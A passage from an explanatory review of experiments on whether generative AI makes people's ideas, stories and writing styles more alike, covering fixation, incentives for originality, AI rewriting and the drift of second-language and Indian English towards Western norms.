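The rows aren't comparable with each other, because an average of a few ideas is much noisier than an average of hundreds. Within each row, ChatGPT made different people's ideas more alike but had no detectable effect on the spread of each person's ideas. People also covered more categories of idea with ChatGPT (8.6 on average) than with the cards (6.8), whereas fixation would be expected to reduce the number.

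The result favours the shared-source explanation, but it doesn't rule out fixation. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a small effect within individuals. It also compared ChatGPT with another source of ideas, not with a blank page. If image search fixates people about as much as Midjourney does, ChatGPT and the cards might have fixated people to a similar degree. Someone making a list can also see when it gets repetitive and correct it, but Nadia is writing only one story and has no list to check. One participant complained about ChatGPT's repetition: "When I want more, I want different more."

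Padmakumar and He's study comes closer to identifying the cause because it compared two kinds of model. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The sessions produced 100 essays of each kind across ten topics. An AI model summarised each essay as a list of main points, and the researchers measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays.

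| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Overlap between essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct points as a share of all points | 79% | 78% | 74% |

The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the others, but those written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. Writers accepted suggestions from both models about equally often, so accepting suggestions doesn't by itself explain the difference. However, InstructGPT's five continuations overlapped with one another much more than GPT-3's did (0.20 compared with 0.11), which is consistent with the narrowing in post-training.

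The software had recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The five-word phrases that the writers typed themselves were no more repetitive with a model than without one. The extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text. The writers' own main points were also equally similar whichever model they used, but InstructGPT's main points were more alike than GPT-3's.

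This is good evidence that people's own phrasing stayed as varied as before, but the evidence about their ideas is less complete. Padmakumar and He caution that the writers' own points in the assisted essays aren't directly comparable with those in the solo essays, so both models could have narrowed people's thinking by the same amount. The overall effect was also small, probably in part because people wrote two-thirds of the text.

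Both studies used models that are now several years old. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They analysed essays from 247 people, who each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. The average embedding similarity between different people's main points rose slightly, from 0.735 without AI to 0.748 with one assistant. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time.

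The assistants in this experiment gave feedback of no more than 50 words at a time instead of continuing the essay, so pasted text is unlikely to be the main cause of the similarity. Apparently, a shared source can also make people's work more alike through advice. Fixation could play a larger role here, because a writer has to turn advice into sentences and could take it in many directions. The shared source and fixation can also work together, with the chatbot giving many people the same idea and fixation making each of them less likely to drop it. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports preliminary signs that the similarity continues after people stop using AI, which copying alone couldn't explain.

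### When the effect should be stronger or weaker

If either explanation is right, people should do better if they think of an idea before asking AI for one. Lennart Meincke, a researcher quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, recommends this. Li, Hu and colleagues' chains are the best test of this, because they varied which job a person did while AI did the rest.

| The person's job | Variety of the final stories |
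|---|---|
| Planning the story | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewing the AI's drafts | 0.21 |
| Revising the AI's drafts | 0.40 |

The first drafts were about equally varied whether a person had planned or written them. The AI's revisions then removed roughly twice as much variety from the drafts people had written as from those they had planned. Rewording seems to preserve a person's plot better than their prose. Stories that people revised kept the most variety because no AI stage came after the last revision, but they also had the lowest average rating for creativity. People who reviewed drafts hardly affected variety, because the AI often didn't follow their advice.

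In these chains, strangers passed each story along, which isn't how one writer works. Anderson and colleagues observed individuals, 23 of whom wrote down some of their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT. Their ideas were no more varied than those of people who went straight to the chatbot. But participants chose their own approach, and the average similarity score was 0.99 in both groups, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

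The same problem affects the evidence on specific requests. Some participants asked ChatGPT to answer as an athlete or a scientist, for example, or to design the toy for a dog. Their ideas were no less alike than those of people who had pasted in the question, but both groups again scored 0.99. Anderson and colleagues argue plausibly that detailed requests should produce more distinctive results, but their data can't confirm it.

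Seeing several suggestions helps only if they differ. Padmakumar and He's writers always had five suggestions to choose from, but InstructGPT still made their essays more alike. Kumar and colleagues gave one group two assistants, GPT-5.2 and Claude, with different jobs. For a creative essay, one commented on imagination and voice, and the other on structure. The similarity of people's ideas in this group was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. This could be due to the second model or to the different jobs, because the experiment changed both at once. The difference from a single assistant fell just short of statistical significance. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

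The form of a suggestion may matter more than the number of suggestions. Anderson and colleagues had thought the cards might homogenise ideas more than ChatGPT, since everyone drew from the same small deck. The cards didn't, and they think this is because nobody can submit "Turn it upside down" as an improvement to a stuffed toy. Each person has to work out what it means, and people reach different answers. ChatGPT's suggestions look finished, so people can use them with little thought. Participants took less responsibility for the ideas they produced with ChatGPT, crediting themselves with 48% on average, compared with 64% for the cards.

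The evidence is mixed on whether people can resist fixation once they know about it. Smith and colleagues' instruction to be different didn't work, but *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) reports some success from teaching master's students how fixation happens, though the experiment involved only 12 teams. A break may also help. Smith describes word-puzzle experiments in which people escaped a misleading clue more easily as time passed, although the 23-minute delay made no significant difference to the toys and creatures.

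Experience doesn't make people immune to suggestions. Design engineers copied examples in the early fixation studies, and the writers in Padmakumar and He's study all had experience of writing or copyediting. Experts may still resist suggestions better than beginners, since they have more alternatives in mind, but neither result shows whether they do.

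## Experiments on the diversity of people's ideas and stories

Several later experiments build on or challenge Doshi and Hauser's study of very short stories. Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to write with access to no AI ideas, one idea or up to five.

Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Writers with access to GPT-4 could click a button to get a three-sentence summary of a story on their topic, but they couldn't reword the request or paste the summary into their story. Almost nine in ten requested at least one summary, and those allowed up to five requested 2.55 on average.

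Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some writers had received help, and scored them from 1 to 9. The novelty score combines ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score combines ratings of how well the story suited its audience, whether it could grow into a book and whether a publisher was likely to develop it.

| | No AI ideas | One idea | Up to five ideas |
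|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Novelty | about 3.8 | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | about 5.0 | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |

Even the largest of these gains is less than half a point on the nine-point scale. Readers also found stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas more enjoyable, better written and less boring, though no funnier. The writers didn't seem to notice the improvement, since they gave their own stories about the same scores with or without access to AI.

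Before writing, everyone had to name ten unrelated words, a test that Wenger and Kenett later gave to models. People with low scores gained most from the AI ideas. When they had up to five, their stories were 10.7% more novel and 11.5% more useful, which brought them level with the high scorers. The high scorers' stories hardly changed, and Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI made the best stories better than what creative people could write alone.

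This levelling of scores is different from homogenisation, because two stories can both score 6 and have nothing in common. The levelling may also not happen in every setting. *Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity*, which covers two studies with 442 people, concludes that people still differ in creativity when they use AI.

### What the 10.7% is a percentage of

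Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and measured how close it was to the average of all the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.871 points, and access to five raised it by 0.718. They then divided both rises by 8.10 points, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the unaided stories:

0.871 ÷ 8.10 ≈ 10.7%

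0.718 ÷ 8.10 ≈ 8.9%

The 10.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI made the stories 10.7% more alike or removed a tenth of their variety. (The 10.7% gain in novelty among low scorers is a separate result that coincidentally has the same value.) The percentages also depend heavily on two extreme stories. If the least typical unaided story had scored four points lower, the gap between the two would have been 12.1 points, and the same rise of 0.871 would have been 7.2%.

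The writers clearly used the ideas. Unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.85 to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic. The average was 4.29 points higher for people with access to one idea and 4.11 points higher for people with access to five. These averages include the 23 people who had access but never asked for an idea, so the effect on those who read one was probably a little larger.

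These writers had to type every sentence themselves, so shared prose style is less likely to explain the extra similarity here than in studies where people paste in a chatbot's text. The study also has the matched baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) point out that similarity scores within a group aren't independent, since every story is part of the comparison for every other story. Standard tests therefore understate the uncertainty. Doshi and Hauser used ordinary regression, so their evidence for the rise in similarity is probably somewhat weaker than their p-values suggest. Jo and Raghavan allowed for this in their own experiments and still found that AI made people's writing more alike.

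A more practical objection is that all the AI ideas on a topic came from one model and one fixed request, and few people use a chatbot that way. A later version of the experiment drew the ideas from a range of AI personas, and its results suggest that some of the loss of diversity comes from this uniformity. But people who write their own requests can also end up with the same idea.

### Nine toys with the same name

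Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked people to think of gifts, find new uses for household items and design toys from everyday objects. Each person submitted one idea. Outside raters judged the ideas of people who used ChatGPT to be more creative, on average, than those of people who searched the web or worked unaided.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed the data to see how much the ideas differed from one another. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, while the ideas people had without ChatGPT were all different. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

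Percentages like these can overstate how repetitive a set of ideas is, because an idea stops being unique as soon as it matches any other. Suppose each pair of ideas in a group of 50 has a 6% chance of matching, independently of the other pairs. The chance that an idea matches none of the other 49 is 0.94^49, or about 5%, so almost every idea would overlap with another even though about 94% of pairs did not match. The toys were probably more repetitive than that, since Knowledge at Wharton describes nearly all of them as variations on one concept.

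The toy was the most striking example, so the results across all five experiments are a better guide. Meincke and his colleagues made 45 comparisons between ideas from ChatGPT users and ideas from other people, and the ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of them. The pattern held under other measures of similarity. One experiment showed no clear drop in variety, which the researchers think is because the task left little room for it.

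Participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, as in Anderson and colleagues' study, so some of the sameness came from the users. Letting people write their own prompts doesn't increase diversity much if they all ask for the same thing.

Axios' *Study* (2025) also reports that the people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. A search engine is a shared source too, but it doesn't generate a finished, named toy for its users. The model's age may explain part of the gap, since GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's, though still much less varied than people's.

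### How large the effect is across studies

The toy experiment suggests an enormous effect and the story experiment a modest one. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone, and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The increase held up in further checks and wasn't explained by publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often.

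A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the size as d = 0.334. In general,

d = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the scores normally vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AI-assisted work picked at random would have a higher similarity score than an unaided one about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

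Someone comparing two stories would not notice such a difference, but it matters more in a large collection. Suppose an editor calls two stories near-duplicates if they are at least as similar as the closest 1% of unaided pairs. If AI raises the similarity of all pairs by 0.334 standard deviations, about 2.3% of pairs would meet that standard. The table shows how many near-duplicates the editor would find.

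| Stories submitted | Pairs | Near-duplicates without AI | Near-duplicates with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5,000 | 11,600 |

A stricter definition would make the increase steeper. If only one unaided pair in 1,000 counted as near-duplicates, the number of such pairs would almost triple with AI help. These counts are only illustrative, because the 19 studies used several kinds of score, including some based on human judgment, and not all compared works pair by pair.

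The effect also varied by task. PsyPost explains that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into divergent thinking (such as listing creative uses for a paperclip), idea generation (such as suggesting ways to improve public transport), writing and visual art. The effect was strongest for idea generation, and they found no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article whose authors include Doshi and Hauser, compares several experiments and finds a similar contrast. Similarity rose only slightly for the eight-sentence stories, but markedly when people worked with AI on business ideas for the circular economy, which aims to reuse materials rather than discard them.

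This may be compatible with the explanation for the one brainstorming experiment that showed no clear drop, which was that its task was too constrained. If a task has only a few workable answers, people already repeat one another and AI has little variety to remove. If it has many workable answers but one obvious type of solution, people can give varied answers while a model keeps producing the obvious type. A very open task gives users more room to develop a suggestion in different directions. The largest losses of diversity would then occur on moderately constrained tasks, although nobody seems to have tested this by varying the constraints within one experiment.

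The benefit to individuals is hard to weigh against the loss of variety, although it looks larger. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combines 44 studies and finds that people with AI outperformed people without it on creative tasks by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). It also warns of possible publication bias. The 0.54 is measured in standard deviations of people's performance and the 0.334 in standard deviations of similarity scores, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

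De Rooij and Biskjaer describe their result as a reorganisation of creative diversity, not a loss of creativity. More similar work isn't necessarily worse, but to call the change a reorganisation, they would need to show that variety has increased somewhere else, and they can't infer that from a rise in similarity.

### Paying people to stand out

Participants in these experiments often have little reason to write something different from everyone else. Doshi and Hauser, for example, offered no reward for a good or unusual story. A participant paid a flat fee might accept the first reasonable idea and finish early, whereas a novelist or a college applicant has much more to lose by sounding like everyone else.

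Jo and Raghavan tested this in two experiments. In one, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group worked alone. The other half had to use a GPT-5 mini chat window at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked.

The researchers also told half the participants in each group that the most original entries would win bonuses, and the rest that bonuses depended on technical quality. This made four groups of 50 for the stories and four groups of 100 for the pitches. Everyone who finished actually received the same bonus afterwards, which couldn't have affected the writing.

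To stop the unaided groups from using AI, the software blocked pasting from outside and ended the session if someone repeatedly left the page. It also saved the text every five seconds so the researchers could look for people who typed suspiciously smoothly. Someone could still have copied from a phone while pretending to hesitate, but these safeguards are much better than asking people whether they cheated.

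Among people with the chatbot, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for a complete draft at some point. The first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". The table shows how much more similar the AI-assisted texts were than unaided texts written for the same reward, as measured by one widely used embedding model.

| | First AI draft | Final text | Share of the extra similarity left |
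|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, quality rewarded | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Stories, originality rewarded | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Pitches, quality rewarded | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
| Pitches, originality rewarded | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

People removed much of the sameness as they turned first drafts into final texts. Studies of chatbot output alone will therefore overstate how alike users' work becomes. But the final texts were still more alike than unaided ones. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 tests, which covered both experiments, both rewards and seven embedding models.

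Using several measures also helps check whether a result depends on the choice of embedding. For stories, the difference disappeared on measures of words and phrases but remained on most embeddings. The writers seem to have changed the chatbot's wording more than its style or narrative.

Rewarding originality worked best for the pitches. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote significantly more varied pitches on six of the seven embeddings. On the embedding in the table, this reward offset 74% of the extra similarity that AI caused under the quality reward, with a margin of error of 35 percentage points. For the stories, most estimates were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people.

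The reward may have changed what people wrote about more than how they wrote it. For the pitches, the share offset was between 66% and 79% when measured with four general-purpose embeddings, but 8% and 28% with two designed to capture style. The margins of error for the style figures are too wide to confirm this difference.

The 74% also depends on the two rewards Jo and Raghavan compared. They told people in the originality group to stand out, whereas the quality rubric for pitches included marks for mentioning the camera's features and a warning that originality wouldn't count. Most real writing probably falls between these extremes. But the rubric can't be the whole explanation, because the unaided pitches were about equally similar under both rewards when measured with the same embedding.

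In Azad and Baten's game, people who care more about standing out are less likely to use the model. Jo and Raghavan's participants kept using a chatbot when they were rewarded for originality, but they copied less of what it wrote. In a typical pitch, 67% of the three-word phrases came from the chatbot, compared with 87% when participants were rewarded for quality.

Story writers who copied less from the AI than the median produced work about as varied as that of people without AI. Participants chose how much to copy, so this doesn't prove that copying less would make someone's writing more distinctive. One participant, a novelist who objected to using AI in creative writing, would probably have written an unusual story anyway.

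Spending more time on prompts didn't seem to help much with variety. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% longer composing prompts than those in the quality group, without a matching gain in variety. Experience with AI tools didn't help either. Story writers who copied more rated their familiarity with AI writing tools at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for the others. People may get better at using chatbots to finish a piece of writing without learning to make it different from other people's.

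An AI judge, GPT-6-Luna, gave modestly lower marks for technical quality to texts from the originality groups. Its marks for 40 of the stories were close to a human grader's. Among AI-assisted pitches with the same total mark (from 5 to 8 out of 8), those from the originality group were still more varied, so careless writing doesn't explain the extra variety, at least for pitches.

These results partly address the objection that the participants were paid amateurs. Participants rewarded for standing out lost less variety, so experiments without such a reward may overstate the loss in competitive fields. But a small bonus is a weak substitute for the incentives of a career, and neither Doshi and Hauser nor Jo and Raghavan specifically recruited professional writers.

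The tasks were also short. Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect might fade in longer stories if a three-sentence idea gives the writer too little guidance. A novelist makes thousands of decisions after choosing a premise and has plenty of room to move away from it. But if the novelist consults the model about each chapter, its suggestions could influence the book at many more points. Experiments with 350-word stories can't show which of these matters more.

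### When AI is one member of the group

Most of these experiments compare a person using AI with a person working alone, but without AI, many people would talk to a colleague. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment in which 202 university students in Germany worked with another student, Google or ChatGPT on tasks such as imagining a world without food. According to the headline, human collaboration still had an advantage. But a better partner doesn't necessarily make a population's ideas more varied, and testing that would require comparing ideas across many pairs.

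Groups can also include AI as a member instead of giving each person a private assistant. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups in a game where they tried to guess a hidden word. Players scored points for guesses close to it in meaning and could see the best guess from previous players. The mixed groups performed best and still made very varied guesses.

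This partly supports Nguyen and colleagues' formula, in which a group can gain variety when its human and AI members contribute different things. Both the people and the models changed their strategies when they played together. But guessing a word isn't much like writing a story. The game has a right answer, so players need variety only until they find it, and they can see a leading guess and decide to try something else. The nine people who invented the Build-a-Breeze Castle worked independently, so they couldn't see each other's ideas and choose something different.

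Groups that combined different AI systems also got some of the improvement in performance, though less than groups that included people. This bears on the objection that most experiments give everyone the same model. Judging by Wenger and Kenett's results, using different models would probably restore only part of the lost variety. Kumar and colleagues gave some participants two assistants, but everyone in that group had the same two, so the study doesn't settle the question. A direct test would give each writer a different model and compare their work with that of writers who all share one.

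## Rewriting and autocomplete: what happens to personal and cultural style

Many people want AI's help only with wording. They ask a chatbot to polish a finished draft, or they type in an email program that offers to complete their sentences. The plot or argument is their own, so the main risk is to their style, meaning the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone that distinguish one person's writing from another's.

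### Spread and direction

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi use words like "I" and "me" 40, 30 and 20 times per thousand words, and a model uses them 10 times. If each writer moves halfway towards the model, they end up at 25, 20 and 15. The gap between Ana and Chi halves from 20 to 10, which is a loss of spread, and the average falls from 30 to 20, which is a shift towards the model.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe where writers end up after using a model repeatedly:

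new style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ (lambda) is how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 to 1. If everyone has the same λ, the model's style cancels out when one writer's new style is subtracted from another's:

new difference = (1 − λ) × old difference

How much stylistic variety is lost therefore depends on how much people conform to the model's style. That style determines what their writing comes to resemble and who has to change most.

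| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Halfway to a model at 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Halfway to a model at 30 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 30 |

The first model changes Ana's writing three times as much as Chi's, and the second doesn't change Ben's at all. Measuring only how similar the three writers' work had become would show no difference between the two models.

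### What polishing removes

The largest study of rewriting is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Its three studies cover seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

In one experiment, the researchers asked three models to rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. They used neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They then scored every version for complexity by averaging five features, including the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. The table shows how the variance of these scores changed, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

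| Model and request | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the statistically significant falls in variance as 21% to 50%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of variance, therefore fell by about 11% to 29%. The abstracts became more varied when Llama corrected their grammar, so the effect isn't universal. Complexity is also only one part of style, and two writers with the same score could still differ in humour or warmth.

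The team also tracked Reddit stories, research abstracts and local news articles over several years. In all three, the variance of complexity trended downwards after ChatGPT's release. Earlier AI use helped predict later variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news. This fits the experiment. But the abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

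After ChatGPT's release, writing became more complex on average, and its complexity varied less. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, wrongly reports that AI use reduced the complexity of language.

Style also carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's traits from their writing, using speeches in the US Congress and texts by people who had answered questionnaires about their personality, empathy or moral values. They then tested the programs on the same texts after AI had rewritten them. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how much of the programs' advantage over random guessing was lost after rewriting.

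| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Some of this loss may come from the test itself, because the programs had learned only from original texts and might have done better after training on rewritten ones. The researchers also checked whether known links between words and traits survived rewriting. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations. Rewriting reduced the difference to 0.09. But the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words was as strong as before. A few links that the paper counts as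 lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns went from 0.064 to 0.055 and just missed statistical significance.

The programs also tended to err in the same direction, labelling the writers of rewritten texts as male, Democratic, and older and less empathetic than they really were. I wouldn't take the labels for age, gender and party too literally, because the programs learned them from congressional speeches, some of them from the nineteenth century. People who read a rewritten email today might not get the same impression of its writer.

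### Does the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting mostly preserves meaning. The embedding similarity between a text and its rewritten version was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewritten versions and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised the essay without AI after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to three newer models and asked for changes ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument.

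In a two-dimensional plot of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction, ending in an area with no human essays. Such plots can mislead, as the plot of the time metaphors did, but the models also changed word counts consistently. When asked for a general revision, all three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed the frequency of most types of word by less than 5%.

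Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, but dropped the "perhaps".

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A similarity of 0.95 sounds like almost no change, but it leaves room for a noticeable shift. If two embeddings each have a length of 1, the distance between them is

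distance = √(2 × (1 − similarity))

which is about 0.32 for a similarity of 0.95. On one embedding model, Abdulhai and colleagues report shifts of 0.23 to 0.31 for what they call minimal edits with expert comments. The two teams used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they don't contradict each other. Embeddings can also miss a reversal like the one in the student's essay, because swapping "perks" and "cons" leaves the topic and most of the words unchanged.

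The size of the change also depends on the request. The "minimal" request was for a rewrite of the essay at a similar length, not for small edits. The grammar request was narrower, and without the expert's comments it produced shifts of only 0.010 to 0.013, measured with another embedding model. With the comments, the shifts in the reported cases were about three times as large, at 0.033 to 0.042. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that changed the argument may have been following them. The evidence that a plain grammar check substantially changes an essay's meaning is therefore weak, although a single reversed sentence can matter a great deal to its author.

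The kind of text probably explains some of the rest. A story about a prisoner tied to a chair is still the same story if the straps "squeak" instead of "creak", but an opinion essay depends on small words such as "perhaps". *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), a study of second-language essays, supports this distinction. It reports that AI polishing kept the main claims but removed much of the language writers use to address readers and show their own attitude. The models sometimes made tentative statements more certain and sometimes did the reverse.

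### Putting a personal voice back

A writer could let a model write the draft and then edit it to sound more personal. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* Each person planned the details of six texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote three alone, and for the other three they edited drafts that a model had written from their details.

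Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards each person's own style, and more towards that style than towards other people's. But the edited texts were still much closer in style to AI writing than to the same person's unaided writing. They were also more alike than the unaided texts, though less alike than the unedited drafts.

On average, an edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to its own author's unaided writing. The unaided texts were written for different tasks, which may explain some of that gap. Even so, participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone.

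People seem to notice the loss of their own voice more when AI does more of the writing. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied. They were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with weaker opinions may have let it write more.

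### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Autocomplete offers only a few words at a time, so people have less to edit. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested its effect on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever they paused.

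The AI's first food suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. Three Indian participants who received suggestions chose sushi, while none of those without suggestions did, but these numbers are too small to show that AI changed anyone's preferences.

The descriptions changed more clearly. One Indian participant, writing alone about Diwali, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but devoted much of the essay to sweets, gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Apart from a few details, the second essay could have been about Christmas. A participant writing about biryani without AI mentioned the Malabar recipe, nutmeg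 and date chutney, while another writing with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Because different people wrote these essays, they illustrate the pattern but don't prove that AI removed any particular detail.

The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 when both groups used it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States.

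Greater similarity between Indian and American essays doesn't show which group's writing changed, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays when only one group used AI. Indian participants' essays were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays when written with AI than without it, while AI moved the Americans' essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian ones. The suggestions therefore seem to have shifted the Indian participants' writing further.

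This evidence for direction is only suggestive. As in Doshi and Hauser's study, the similarity scores aren't independent, so the tests understate the uncertainty. Indian participants also used more of the AI's text (53% of their essays on average, compared with 42% for Americans), which could explain why they moved further. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this reliance is part of how the harm occurs, because people in different cultures trust and use AI differently. That is reasonable as an account of what happens in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model's Western bias.

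The emails suggest that the change goes beyond festivals and food. A program could distinguish Indian from American authors 83% of the time when they wrote without AI, but only 60% of the time when they used it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

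### Whose English becomes the common one

AI editing can also remove traces of a writer's native language from second-language English. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports that a program identified the writer's native language, out of nine, 88.9% of the time before editing but only 28.7% of the time after the heaviest AI editing. The program's clues had included more than grammatical mistakes, so the editing did more than correct errors.

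That result shows that the writing became less varied, but not which style it moved towards. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) gives some evidence on this from research abstracts. After AI had rewritten the abstracts, a program correctly identified as little as 11% of those by British authors in one set, and it labelled more texts from other groups as American. British authors already write fluent English, so the rewriting changed their variety of English rather than correcting it.

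The same issue arises when a model treats a correct local expression as a mistake. In Indian offices, "Kindly revert back" is a formal way to ask for a reply, and a model may change it to "Please respond". *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) argues that this change removes the original's respect for hierarchy. Across several varieties of English, the models in that study removed 71.5% of expressions that carry this kind of social meaning. The study used a list of 108 expressions and automated checks, so it doesn't show how much speakers of those varieties would mind. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules.

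As with Ana, Ben and Chi, the people whose writing differs most from the model's have to change the most. Someone who already writes formal American English may lose very little. An Indian manager who uses the same assistant may save time but lose a way of being polite, and colleagues may be less able to tell how the manager sees their relationship.

### What second-language writers gain

But a strong foreign accent in written English can put the writer at a disadvantage, and many would be glad to lose it. A researcher who has to publish in English may care much more about making the paper clear to reviewers than about keeping signs of their background in the prose. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding personal traits can also protect people from surveillance and discrimination.

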